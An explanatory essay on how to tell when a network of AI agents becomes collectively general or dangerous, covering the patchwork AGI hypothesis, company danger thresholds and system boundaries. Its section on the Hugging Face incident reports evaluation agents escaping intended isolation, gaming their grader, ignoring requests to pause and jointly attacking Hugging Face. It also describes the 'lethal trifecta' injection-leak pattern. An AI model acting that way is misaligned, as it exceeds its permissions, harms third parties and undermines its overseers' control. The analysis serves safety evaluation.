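# Detecting when a network of AI agents becomes collectively general or dangerous

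## What would it mean for a network of AI agents to cross a threshold?

A network of AI agents is a set of AI systems that exchange messages, tasks, payments or files, under one operator or many. Companies build these networks because several agents can divide a job that is too long or too varied for one. Dividing the work also lets a group do things that no member could do alone, as a hospital carries out operations that no single employee could. Most safety tests evaluate one model at a time, so a network could become very capable, or capable of serious harm, while every model in it passes its tests. Nobody has yet validated a method for detecting when that happens.

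### Models, agents and networks

Each agent in a network is built around a model, a program trained on large amounts of data that produces text, code or other output in response to an input. A language model on its own answers and stops. An agent is a model placed in a loop, with instructions, memory and tools such as a web browser, so that it can take a step, read the result and choose the next step. Programmers call the software around the model the scaffold. The same model can fail a programming task when given only a prompt and complete it once a scaffold lets it run its code and see the error messages.

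Some networks have an orchestrator, which is an agent or an ordinary program that splits a task and assigns the pieces to other agents. In others, agents find each other's services through shared standards, such as the Model Context Protocol, which connects AI systems to tools and data, and Agent2Agent, which carries messages between agents.

A capability evaluation tests what a system can do at its best. Evaluators set tasks, score the results and compare the score with a level fixed beforehand. Elicitation, the effort to bring out the system's best performance, can determine the result. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for models that could cause severe harm, evaluators use the most capable settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses, and the best scaffolds available at the time. Automated tests come first, and slower studies with human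 experts or laboratory work can follow. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model may do in real use, because scaffolds keep improving.

### Generality and danger

People who worry about AI "crossing a threshold" often conflate two thresholds, generality and danger. Generality is a matter of breadth. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can perform any task that humans can routinely perform, which is one definition among several. The danger threshold concerns a single harmful ability at a stated level, and AI companies have set such levels. OpenAI has two, High and Critical, and counts the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, as severe harm. Anthropic states its levels in its *Responsible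 Scaling Policy* (2026).

| Ability | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Known or non-novel chemical and biological weapons | High: the model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered | The system significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds to obtain and deploy weapons that could cause catastrophic damage |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Critical: the model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the full production cycle of a regulated or novel biological threat without human intervention | The system replaces the scarce, world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit |
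| Cyberattack, lower level | High: the model automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automates the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities | No level in its table |
| Cyberattack, upper level | Critical: the model finds and exploits unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out novel attacks from a high-level goal | No level in its table |

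A network could cross one of these thresholds while remaining far from general. If a group of agents can together map a company's systems, find weaknesses and exploit them, and can run a whole operation this way against a reasonably hardened target, it has the ability that OpenAI calls High, even if it can't do unrelated tasks such as planning a school timetable. A network could also, at least in principle, match people at every kind of task and still fall short of Critical, because that level involves finding unknown flaws in many hardened systems, which humans don't routinely do.

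A single model has already reached a danger threshold without any agreement about what counts as general. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical cyber level for its model Astra. By September 1, it had decided that Astra meets the threshold "with the right tools and access", according to its *Path to Astra*. That judgment depends on the model's tools and access as well as the model itself.

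OpenAI words most of its thresholds in terms of "the model", although its framework also covers any agentic system, including one for internal use only, that substantially advances the frontier. Anthropic refers to "AI systems", and its threshold for automated research comes closest to a collective one. Anthropic will consider it met if its models could replace its entire staff of research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically, to about double its earlier rate, for reasons that likely include automation. The natural candidate to replace an entire staff is a large number of agents working together. The staff-replacement condition also sets a maximum cost, which most definitions of general intelligence lack.

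The wording of these thresholds is not settled. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified its definition of the research threshold after readers had found it unclear, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its framework as models approached or reached the Critical levels. OpenAI's leaders have since proposed limits on how far superintelligent systems may exceed human ability. They would base the limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the continuation of a text, along with other evaluations. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. It would also miss gains from teamwork, since adding agents to a network does not change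 how well each model predicts text.

### One operator or many owners

Sometimes one company runs every agent in a network, as when a software firm puts an orchestrator in charge of a few dozen coding agents. That company chooses the agents, pays for the computing, can keep the logs, and can test the whole network before deploying it.

In an open ecosystem, agents with different owners find one another, trade services and then separate. Nobody has a full list of the members, and nobody can test the whole network at once. Owners may delete, restart or copy agents, and agents may create sub-agents. *Distributional AGI Safety* distinguishes two ways that ability can build up among agents. They may form something like a firm, which acts as a unit, or something like a financial market, where prices combine the decisions of participants who pursue only their own aims. A firm of agents at least has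 a boundary that an inspector could look for, while a market may not have one.

Tomašev and colleagues worry most about networks that nobody designed as a whole, because a developer who sets out to build a modular AGI can build safeguards into it. Their reasoning seems right about recognizing when a network has crossed a threshold. It is less reassuring about danger, since an operator with full control of a network may not want to check for harm, or may even intend it. The tools for checking are also limited for both kinds of network. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), a proposal for governing economies of agents, describes the same gap between verifying each agent and assuring the system they form.

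### The patchwork AGI hypothesis

Tomašev and colleagues start from the unevenness of current AI. Models can reason at doctoral level on some hard problems and then make embarrassing mistakes on easy ones. Scaffolds add to the unevenness, because one that makes an agent good at legal research may make it worse at everything else. Agents with different gaps can cover for one another by passing a task to an agent with the right skill or tool, or by breaking it into pieces that others can manage. The *patchwork AGI hypothesis* is that general capability may first appear this way, in a network whose members all fall short of it. Eric Drexler's Comprehensive AI Services model of 2019 had a similar idea, in which superintelligent abilities arise from many bounded services working together, and Tomašev and colleagues add the consequences for safety.

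In one illustration, four AI agents together produce a financial analysis report that, by assumption, none of them could produce alone. Agent A, the orchestrator, asks Agent B to search for market news and company filings. Agent C, which specialises in reading documents, extracts figures such as revenue and net income. Agent D, which can run code, analyses the trends. Agent A then writes the summary.

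The paper also gives an economic reason to expect networks of specialists. The best general model costs too much for most tasks, so businesses buy something cheaper that is good enough, and a market develops for specialised agents and the software that routes work to them. Even if the best models became much cheaper, a specialist might still be slightly cheaper. The network's density depends on the cost of connecting agents to each other and to existing work. If that cost stays high, the network stays sparse and the risk falls.

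This is a decent case that such networks will exist. The hypothesis that a network will be general *first* is a separate claim, and it is either nearly trivial or quite bold. The nearly trivial version is that, ignoring coordination losses, a network should reach any given level no later than its strongest member, because it can always hand that member the whole task. The bold version is that the network gets there far enough ahead for the lead to matter. Tomašev and colleagues don't measure that lead. Their position paper is about a future large-scale network, and they say it does not describe the present one. Their picture of single agents is also out of date, since they say most models can only complete software tasks that take under three hours of work, which is no longer true of the strongest systems.

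If the hypothesis is nevertheless true, people might not recognise when a network of agents became an AGI. A single AGI would presumably have a developer who could run standard tests on it before release, but a patchwork would have no release. It might form slowly, as agents with new skills joined the network one after another. It might also form quickly if someone introduced an orchestrator that was much better at matching tasks to agents, and the network's ability would then jump although no model in it had changed. It could conceivably form even without an orchestrator, through agents that borrow or buy one another's skills.

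They propose that a network counts as a patchwork AGI if it can "routinely solve tasks that no individual constituent agent can solve alone", across enough cognitive domains to meet a threshold for general intelligence. Because such a network may emerge continuously, with no single event to detect, they would also track how fast its collective capability grows. That is sensible, but it cannot replace a threshold, because a growth rate can be used to estimate how much time is left only once someone has decided which level of capability matters.

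### What the criterion leaves open

The authors give their criterion in words. In symbols, let $p_N(t)$ be the probability that the network completes task $t$ within a budget $B$, let $p_i(t)$ be the same probability for member $i$ working alone, and let $r$ be the success rate that counts as "routinely". The network has a surplus on task $t$ when

$$p_N(t) \ge r \quad \text{and} \quad \max_i \, p_i(t) < r.$$

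Tomašev and colleagues then require such tasks to span enough domains. They do not specify the set of tasks, the value of $r$, the budget, the number of domains or the conditions under which a member works "alone", and each of these choices can change whether a network counts as crossing the threshold.

*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues formally that "this system is AGI" has no definite meaning until the speaker specifies a family of tasks, a distribution over them (how much each kind of task counts), a measure of performance and a budget. The distribution matters because it can determine whether a system qualifies. Suppose the bar is 80% overall, and a network succeeds on 95% of office tasks and 20% of tasks that involve planning physical work. If office work makes up nine tenths of the mix, the network scores 87.5% and passes. If the two kinds count equally, the same network scores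 57.5% and fails. Requiring success on every task, as the phrase "any task that humans can routinely perform" seems to do, would avoid the need to choose weights, but a single odd failure would then disqualify a system, and few people would want to use the term that way.

Breadth causes a different difficulty. A translation program and a spreadsheet already have a surplus on any job that needs both, so the "no member alone" half of the criterion is very easy to satisfy, and the result depends almost entirely on an amount of breadth that nobody has specified. If one member of a network can do 95% of what people do and the other members fill in the rest, the whole network is general, but its surplus covers only the last 5%. That network fails the criterion if the surplus itself must be broad. It would make more sense to require breadth in everything the network can do and measure the surplus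 separately, although the criterion's wording suggests the stricter reading.

A fair single-agent baseline gives one agent the same total budget as the group. Ten agents working for an hour use about ten times as much computing as one agent working for an hour, and the single agent might have solved the problem in ten hours. A spending limit matters just as much for the network, because few people could use its ability if it can solve a task only at extreme expense. A threshold can include such a limit, as Anthropic's factor of five does.

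"Alone" is the hardest term to define, as the financial report example shows. The group outperforms its members because only Agent B can search, only Agent C can read documents and only Agent D can run code. If Agent A's scaffold included all three tools and its model were good enough, much of the surplus would disappear. Commercial assistants now come with all three, so one strong agent can do much of what the example assigns to four. It is also unclear whether an agent that starts copies of itself still counts as working alone.

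The best single agent also keeps improving. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025 on a capture-the-flag exercise, in which contestants break into deliberately vulnerable systems, and that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. Suppose a group of GPT-5 agents had scored 60% that August, a large surplus over a single agent. Three months later, a single GPT-5.1-Codex-Max agent would have beaten the group, and a network that upgraded its members could have lost its surplus while becoming more capable.

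The company frameworks avoid this problem by fixing part of the comparison. OpenAI measures help with biological weapons against the tools of 2021, and Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons refers to a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A criterion that compares a network with its own current members has no fixed baseline. That might be tolerable for judging generality, but relying on it to judge danger would be a serious mistake, because the harm a network can do depends on what it can do as a whole, whatever its members could do separately. The surplus does indicate how much of the network's ability would be missed by testing its members one by one.

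## Why can tests of individual models miss what a network can do?

Tests of individual models can miss much of what a network can do, because connected agents can pool skills and permissions, divide up work that is too long for one of them, and check each other's answers. The people who deploy the agents may also use a different scaffold from the one in the test.

### Skills and permissions that fit together

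Suppose a company runs two accounting agents. One can add suppliers to the payment system, and the other can approve invoices. Neither can pay a fake supplier on its own, because that takes both steps. Companies have long split these duties between human clerks for the same reason. If the two agents can exchange messages and will act on each other's requests, the split no longer prevents this, even though neither agent's permissions have changed.

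An evaluator could find the problem by giving one test agent both permissions, but would first have to think of combining them, and a system with 100 permissions has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. In the long run, skills are probably less of a worry than permissions, because a better model may have all the skills in the financial report example but does not come with more permissions.

### Work too long for one agent

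A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. If a program's source code is five times that long, five agents could each read and summarize a part, and a sixth could use the summaries to answer questions about the whole program. This method fails when a flaw depends on two lines in different parts and neither summary mentions them. Some tasks divide better than others, and *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent* (Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues) cites early evidence that teams suit parallel work while single agents may do better at step-by-step reasoning.

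Time limits can also make tests miss what a network can do. If evaluators stop every run after eight hours, an agent scores nothing on a job that takes thirty. Four agents working in turn, each leaving notes for the next, might finish it. One agent with thirty hours and its own notes might finish it too, and evaluators could check this by running a single-agent baseline. Such baselines are expensive, though, and a large company or a determined attacker may spend far more than an evaluator can.

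### Checking by others

Suppose an agent gets a problem right 30% of the time. A second agent reviews each answer, and accepts 90% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones. If the first agent keeps trying until the reviewer accepts something, the probability that the accepted answer is right is

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.9}{0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.1} \approx 0.79.$$

This takes about three attempts on average. If "routinely" means three times out of four, the pair passes and the lone agent fails badly.

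The gain depends on the reviewer. If it accepts half of the wrong answers, the figure drops to 44%. A reviewer built on the same model may well share the first agent's blind spots, so its approval is weaker evidence than an independent reviewer's. A reviewer adds little on tasks where an agent can run its program to see whether it works.

### A different scaffold after the test

Suppose a model gets stuck halfway through a long task when evaluators run it in a single session. Six months later, a customer puts the same model in a scaffold that saves notes between sessions and starts twenty copies whenever one gets stuck. A company that tests only new models would not test it again, because the model has not changed.

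Evaluators can test a model with several scaffolds before release, but not with scaffolds written later, and users may also add tools and skills. OpenAI treats its results as a lower bound, which doesn't indicate how much higher the real figure is. The uncertainty is greatest when evaluators test agents in isolation and a customer then connects them, because the agents can now pool permissions, share work and check each other's output, none of which the test covered.

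### A map of abilities

Pooled abilities are the easiest of these effects to describe exactly. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, represents each ability as a point and each rule of the form "these together yield that" as a directed hyperedge, which is an arrow that can start from several points at once. The arrow fires only when a system has every ability at its start. To find everything that a system can reach, begin with the abilities it has, add whatever the rules yield, and repeat until nothing new appears. The result is the *closure* of the starting set. If $A$ is the starting set and $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of rules $(S, T)$, with ingredients $S$ and results $T$, then $C_0 = A$ and

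$$C_{i+1} = C_i \cup \bigcup_{(S,T)\in\mathcal{F},\; S \subseteq C_i} T.$$

The closure $\mathrm{cl}(A)$ is the set of abilities reached when this process stops adding new ones. Spera calls a system safe if its closure contains no forbidden ability.

Hyland and colleagues mention a security hazard that makes a good example. An assistant becomes very vulnerable if it can see private data, reads untrusted web content and can also send messages anywhere, a pattern known as the "lethal trifecta". Let $d$ be access to private data, $w$ reading the open web, and $x$ sending messages outside the company. Let $i$ be exposure to an outsider's instructions, and let the forbidden ability $f$ be leaking the data to that outsider. There are two rules:

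- $\{w\} \to \{i\}$, because anyone can put instructions on a web page.
- $\{d, i, x\} \to \{f\}$, because a leak takes data, a malicious instruction and a way out.

Agent A is a records assistant that has only $d$. Agent B is a research assistant that has $w$ and $x$.

| System | Start | After one step | After two steps | Reaches $f$? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | $d$ | $d$ | $d$ | No |
| Agent B | $w, x$ | $w, x, i$ | $w, x, i$ | No |
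| A and B together | $d, w, x$ | $d, w, x, i$ | $d, w, x, i, f$ | Yes |

Spera's example is even smaller, with two ingredients and one forbidden result. The effect depends on rules that need more than one ingredient. If every rule needed only one, then anything two agents could reach together, one of them could already reach alone.

Spera works at the company Minerva CQ, and a provisional patent covers his method. He does not claim that the underlying mathematics is new. Logicians have studied the same structure since at least the 1970s, and security researchers have known for decades that harmless privileges can combine into a harmful one. He argues that developers who approve components one by one and then connect them have no guarantee about the result, and a three-point example is enough to prove this.

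Once someone has drawn the map, checking a group takes little computation. For each rule, a program can count the ingredients still missing and lower the count whenever one turns up. With $n$ abilities, $m$ rules and at most $k$ ingredients per rule, the number of steps grows in proportion to $n + mk$. For 1,000 abilities and 10,000 rules with five ingredients each, that is about 51,000 steps, which a laptop can do in a fraction of a second.

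Deciding whether a group can reach a given ability is P-complete. A computer can do it in time that grows no faster than some power of the map's size, but splitting the work among many processors probably can't speed it up enormously. Spera argues this by translating logic circuits into maps. An AND gate becomes a rule with two ingredients, an OR gate becomes two rules with one ingredient each, and the circuit outputs "true" exactly when the group reaches the corresponding ability. He states the theorem for an easier question, whether a group gains any joint ability at all, but the translation supports it only for a named ability.

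Listing every dangerous combination of abilities in advance can be a big job, because there may be far more combinations than rules describing how abilities combine. Suppose a harmful result needs twenty ingredients, and either of two abilities can supply each one. Forty-one rules describe this case, but there are $2^{20}$, or just over a million, sets of abilities that are sufficient for harm and have no unnecessary members. Spera proposes computing the list of such sets once and comparing every new group with it, which is practical only if the list is short. He also claims that checking whether a set belongs on the list is a hard problem (coNP-complete). This seems to be a mistake, because one can compute everything the set makes possible (its closure), then repeat the computation with each member removed to see whether harm is still possible.

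The main difficulty is that someone has to know a combination of abilities is dangerous before writing a rule for it. Spera looked for rules in records of agents at work, and found that 42.6% of 900 tasks from two public collections include a step that needs several abilities at once. Both collections consist of tasks that use several tools, so the share may be lower elsewhere, but such rules do seem to be common. However, records contain only combinations that agents have already used, so this method would miss a dangerous combination that no agent has tried.

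Spera's model also leaves out quantity. An ability is either present or absent, so in the model a thousand copies of an agent can do no more than one. The model also leaves out division of work and mutual checking, unless someone adds points such as "has thirty hours" to the map.

### The Hugging Face incident

The best-documented case of collective work by AI agents involved a group made up almost entirely of copies. In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent has to exploit a particular weakness in a piece of software. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, but many of them found a message board that one agent had improvised.

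For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what happened. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that roughly 1,200 agents used the board and sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13. About 700 of those agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

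The group formed around tasks that single agents could not do. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Many of the 198 were probably impossible. The agents were looking for a way to pass anyway, and hoped that Hugging Face held information about how the scoring worked.

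The agents divided the work: some looked for login details, some investigated weaknesses, and others coordinated. One agent sent out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board during its active periods. Greenblatt (2026), in a separate summary also titled *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, explains that this agent had taken over the work of the agent that started the board, which had the same task and a smaller budget. The handover let the work continue past the limits of one agent. The agents also checked each other's findings, and hundreds of them turned to Hugging Face after one agent had reproduced another's discovery.

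Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own task, and left the results for the others. A lone agent has no use for the result of an experiment that ends its run, so in this respect, at least, the group could do something that no member could do alone.

Anyone who looked only at the scores would have missed all of this, including the most serious thing the agents did. Most of the agents had already cheated to get an answer that the grader would have accepted, and OpenAI says their further effort did not improve their results.

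These agents were individually strong, so this was not a case of weak agents adding up to a dangerous group. About 95% of them were instances of one internal research model, which OpenAI describes as highly capable and comparable in scale to the publicly released GPT-5.6 Sol. The rest were GPT-5.6 Sol itself. The agents behind most of the activity also used unusually high reasoning effort. OpenAI had deactivated the internal model, so Wijk and colleagues could not test how far one instance would have got alone.

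OpenAI believes that pooling work amplified the agents' capabilities "well beyond what any individual agent might achieve alone". Wijk and colleagues are more cautious. They think the group reached milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably would not have reached, but they say it is difficult to tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. By July 13 the agents had still not found the general method of cheating they wanted. They also got in each other's way, and some ignored requests to pause. To settle the question, someone would have to give one agent the group's combined budget and see what it achieved.

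The evidence is also limited because Wijk and colleagues relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the incident, to read more than a thousand transcripts, most of them extremely long. They warn that the model may have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the agents were. Mother Jones reports that Greenblatt expects future investigations to be even harder.

The cooperation was not entirely spontaneous either. OpenAI trains some of its models to delegate tasks to other agents and communicate with them, and it believes the unauthorised communication began as a generalisation of that training. One of its researchers gave Wijk and colleagues a similar explanation, which they did not investigate. This is mildly encouraging for testing, because a tendency to seek out and help other agents is a property of a single model, and evaluators could look for it before any network exists.

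OpenAI also repeated this kind of evaluation with the scaffold and instructions of its public ChatGPT product, and found that the models' tendency to break into infrastructure can drop more than a hundredfold. The models may still be just as able to break in, but the result shows that a test can mislead when its scaffold differs from the one in use. Here, the original test made the models look more prone to break-ins than customers would find them.

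### Had anyone tested groups before?

OpenAI says it intends its agents to remain isolated from one another in most training and evaluation settings, and that it turns on multi-agent features for "some fraction of samples". Its post does not give the fraction or any measure of what the agents could do as a group.

METR's best-known test measures how long a software task a model can complete. *Against the METR graph*, Witkin's essay criticizing the test, quotes METR's paper as stating that none of the tasks involve interacting with other autonomous agents. METR listed this among the ways its tasks differ from real ones, and thought that coordinating or competing with other agents would probably make a task harder. This is reasonable if the other agents are strangers or rivals, but agents that help may make the task easier. Other developers may have tested groups more thoroughly, but these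 two cases suggest that testing agents alone was the normal practice.

### The case for bounded specialists

Hyland and colleagues accept that a group can do things none of its members can, and see this as a reason to build groups. They argue that a large general model learns harmful skills, such as manipulation, along with useful ones, and that it can be difficult to limit the harmful skills without damaging the rest. They propose a *bounded multi-agent system* instead, in which designers give each agent a narrow job, a fixed budget, and a stated list of the data it may see and the tools it may use. The designers also specify what agents can pass to one another and keep records, so that people can trace a failure to the agent responsible.

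Hyland and colleagues admit that this scheme gives less general ability for the same amount of computing, but they consider the tradeoff well worth it. They identify the orchestrator as the scheme's weakest point. If coordinating the specialists takes a fully general agent with access to everything, the designers have rebuilt the large general model they wanted to avoid. Hyland and colleagues suggest giving orchestrators narrow mandates, having several orchestrators check each other, and referring dangerous decisions to humans.

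On Spera's map, this means keeping the ingredients of every harmful rule apart. It is a good plan for a company that designs its own network, because the engineers who write the permissions already know much of the map. Besides giving the ingredients to different agents, the designers have to restrict what passes between them. Agents A and B divide the lethal trifecta between them, but they can still leak the data if they communicate freely.

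The restrictions must also hold. OpenAI intended its ExploitGym agents to be separate, but they found each other anyway. Weaker specialists would presumably find it harder to escape their limits, which favours the proposal. Restrictions are much harder to enforce in an open ecosystem, where nobody can stop a participant from connecting a powerful general agent to everyone else's specialists.

### Even one agent is hard to measure

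To decide whether a network can do more than its members, evaluators need a reliable measure of what the members can do, and this is becoming harder to get. METR estimates that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, can complete half of the software tasks that would take a human programmer 12 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the collection, so METR had few left that could show its upper limit. Stronger models will make the problem worse unless METR adds harder tasks. METR also has limited capacity and may measure new models late or skip some, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

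Tests may also overstate what AI can do. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that mechanically scored tests favour clear-cut tasks, and so make AI look more capable than it is in real workplaces. Lee makes the related point that real jobs often depend on other people and have goals that change during the work.

Suppose a test showed that a network of Opus 4.6 agents could complete half of all 20-hour tasks. The estimate for a single agent is 12 hours, but 20 hours is well inside the uncertainty interval for that estimate, so the network might have no surplus over one agent. Even a network that managed 60 hours would not settle whether a surplus exists.

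## Which agents, tools and people count as the system?

To compare a network with its members, evaluators first have to decide what counts as a member. Tools, hired agents and human colleagues all add to what a network achieves, but there are sensible reasons for leaving each of them out. The line evaluators draw around the network, the *system boundary*, can determine whether they judge it collectively general or dangerous.

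### One network, four boundaries

Suppose a software company runs three agents that maintain a booking program for clinics. One plans, one writes code and one tests it. They share a search tool and a code repository, which stores the program and a record of every change. The planner can also hire outside agents on a marketplace, and a human reviewer approves each change before customers receive it.

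Evaluators give this network 100 varied tasks, most of them unrelated to software, and decide that a system must solve at least 80 to count as general. They run the test four times, each time cutting off everything outside the boundary. The numbers are invented.

| Boundary | What is inside | Tasks solved together | Tasks some member solves alone | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | The code-writing agent and its scaffold | 35 | 35 | 0 |
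| The company's AI | All three agents, the repository and the search tool | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| With hired help | The same, plus the outside agents | 85 | 75 | 10 |
| Everything it can call | The same, plus the human reviewer | 97 | 94 | 3 |

The network is general only if its hired agents are counted. The surplus, meaning the tasks that the group solves but no member solves alone, is largest when only the company's own agents are counted. It almost disappears at the widest boundary, because widening the boundary brings in stronger members. The patchwork AGI criterion requires both breadth and surplus, and in this example no boundary gives much of both.

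Evaluators could instead leave the outside agents connected without counting them as members. The company's network would then solve 85 tasks with a surplus of 45, which is misleadingly high because an outside agent could have solved 35 of those 45 alone.

### People with computers are already general

If the system includes the people its agents can call on, the test for generality is close to trivial. People with computers can already do the cognitive work that people do, so any network that can call on enough of them is general from the start. "Levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) puts this case in its own category, classifying Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where businesses pay people to do small online tasks, as "General Non-AI" at Level 0 of its scale.

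Tomašev and colleagues concede that human participation arguably trivializes the idea of a patchwork AGI. But they argue that a mixed group still counts "in a weaker sense" if the agents outsource only narrow, specialised or physical jobs and remain solely responsible for setting the objectives and coordinating the work.

People who only answer narrow questions chosen by the agents can still supply much of a network's ability. Suppose a network with no medical knowledge writes a patient's report by asking a doctor forty questions, such as whether a shadow on a scan is a fracture. Each question is narrow and the agents choose all of them, but the doctor supplies the medical judgement. The total human contribution therefore matters, and evaluators can measure it by limiting how much help people give. If a clinic's network solves 85 tasks with no human help, 88 with two minutes of help per task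 and 97 with unlimited help, reporting all three results is much more informative than giving a single verdict.

The reply also fits badly with another passage in the same paper, where Tomašev and colleagues describe AGI as a mature economy of agents in which the primary human role is "orchestration and verification". Orchestration is coordination, so if people do it, the agents are not solely responsible for coordinating, and the economy fails even the weaker version of the test.

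When the question is danger, the system has to include the people using it, because one of evaluators' main worries is a malicious person with a capable network. OpenAI's biological thresholds cover cases with and without people. The High threshold concerns a novice working with the model, while one route to Critical has the model working without people.

### Criteria for drawing the line

The easiest way to define the system is to include whatever one person or company can start, stop and change. This criterion, common control, suits regulators because the person or company in control can act on the assessment. It would have been a poor guide to the Hugging Face incident, because OpenAI controlled every agent in its evaluation but most of them never used the message board. In an open ecosystem, common control never counts agents with different owners as one system, so it rules out the unplanned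 kind of patchwork AGI by definition.

Parts that keep working together can be counted as one system. Tomašev and colleagues suggest looking for stable groups whose members communicate heavily, which might function as lasting "intelligence cores". The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers offer a more precise test in *The Extended Mind* (1998). They describe Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes down what he needs to remember, and argue that his notebook is part of his mind because he always has it with him, can consult it easily and trusts it without checking. By the same reasoning, a repository that the agents read before every job and trust without checking is part of the system, while a web page that they look up once and verify is not. But a group can be dangerous without lasting long. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used their message board for less than a week.

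Investigators could also count messages. If three agents send 900 messages a day to one another and 100 to everyone else, 90% of their traffic stays inside the group, which is a reason to treat them as a unit. This works even if nobody knows who owns the agents, as long as somebody has the records. But message volume is a weak guide to importance. A manager who writes "go ahead" once a day may matter more than a logging program that receives thousands of messages.

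Removing a part and repeating the test comes closest to what evaluators want to know, since it measures ability directly. Taken literally, though, this method counts the power station as part of the system, because the agents can't run without electricity. Replacing the part with an ordinary substitute works better. Any supplier's electricity will do, so the power station is excluded, but an agent that knows medical privacy law may be included because there may be no equally good replacement on the market. Removal can also wrongly exclude parts that have duplicates. If two hired agents both know the law, removing either one doesn't reduce the system's ability, so both appear to be outside the system, even though removing both would reduce it a lot.

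The remaining criterion is who sets the goals, which Tomašev and colleagues rely on in their reply about human participation. This criterion gives a strange result for the services model they cite as a forerunner. Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes AI services that reach a superintelligent level while serving "concrete human goals". Such a network could surpass people at every task and still not count as a patchwork AGI, because people would set its objectives.

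Morris and colleagues avoid this problem by rating autonomy separately from ability. At their Autonomy Level 4, the AI drives the interaction while a person gives guidance or performs sub-tasks. This is close to the mixed group that Tomašev and colleagues have in mind. Separate ratings seem better, and *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions, rates the framework highly for making the role of autonomy explicit. Drexler also distinguishes human participation, guidance and monitoring, so evaluators could record whether a person does some of the work, directs it or only watches.

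It can be hard to say where a goal comes from. OpenAI gave its agents the exercise, and the agents chose Hugging Face as a target. In their work on group agents, the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit point out that a group's position can also differ from that of most of its members. Suppose the clinic agents will publish a fix if it both works and is safe, and they vote on each condition separately. Each condition could win a majority, so the group would publish the fix, even though most of the agents think it fails one of the two.

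| Agent | Does the fix work? | Is it safe? | Would this agent publish it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Code writer | Yes | No | No |
| Tester | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the group follows its votes on the two conditions, it publishes a fix that two of its three members would have held back. To predict this, an investigator would need to know the group's decision rule as well as each agent's preference.

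### A case where the criteria disagree

Suppose the clinic network has hired the same agent from another firm every day for six months to check the program against privacy law. This agent exchanges hundreds of messages a day with the planner, and without it the network solves 12 fewer tasks. The human reviewer, a company employee, now only approves changes and decides what the agents should work on next. She sends about two messages a day, and the test score stays the same without her.

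| Criterion | Hired legal agent | Human reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Common control | Outside | Inside |
| Persistence | Inside | Inside |
| Denser exchange inside than outside | Inside | Outside |
| Loss of ability on removal | Inside | Outside |
| Sets the goals | Outside | Inside |

The reviewer and the hired agent get opposite results on every criterion except persistence, and combining the criteria into a single score would hide this disagreement. A regulator deciding who must answer for the network has good reason to include the reviewer and leave out the hired agent, while an evaluator measuring what the network can do should include only the hired agent.

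For judging capability, the best default is probably to replace each part in turn with an ordinary substitute, while limiting human help and reporting it separately. But a network with 20 parts then needs 20 more rounds of testing, plus another 190 to check every pair for duplicates.

### What "general" means for a group

Once evaluators have decided what counts as the system, they need a standard of generality, and most definitions compare a system with individual people. Morris and colleagues define "Competent AGI" as performing at or above the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks, and for each task they compare the system only with people who have the relevant skill. Hardly anyone would reach that level, since few people are as good as the median accountant, translator and programmer at once. The standard therefore suits an organisation better than a person. Morris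 and colleagues also judge a system by what it can do, regardless of how it does it, so a group can qualify in principle.

"Levels of AGI" leaves open whether tests should allow tools and what proportion of the tasks a system must pass, though it suggests a very high proportion, probably below 100%. It also requires a general system to learn new skills, which is ambiguous for a network that can hire other agents. If the network's planner needs Portuguese and finds an agent that speaks it, the network gains a skill without any agent learning one. Judged by results alone, that counts as learning, as long as the marketplace is part of the system.

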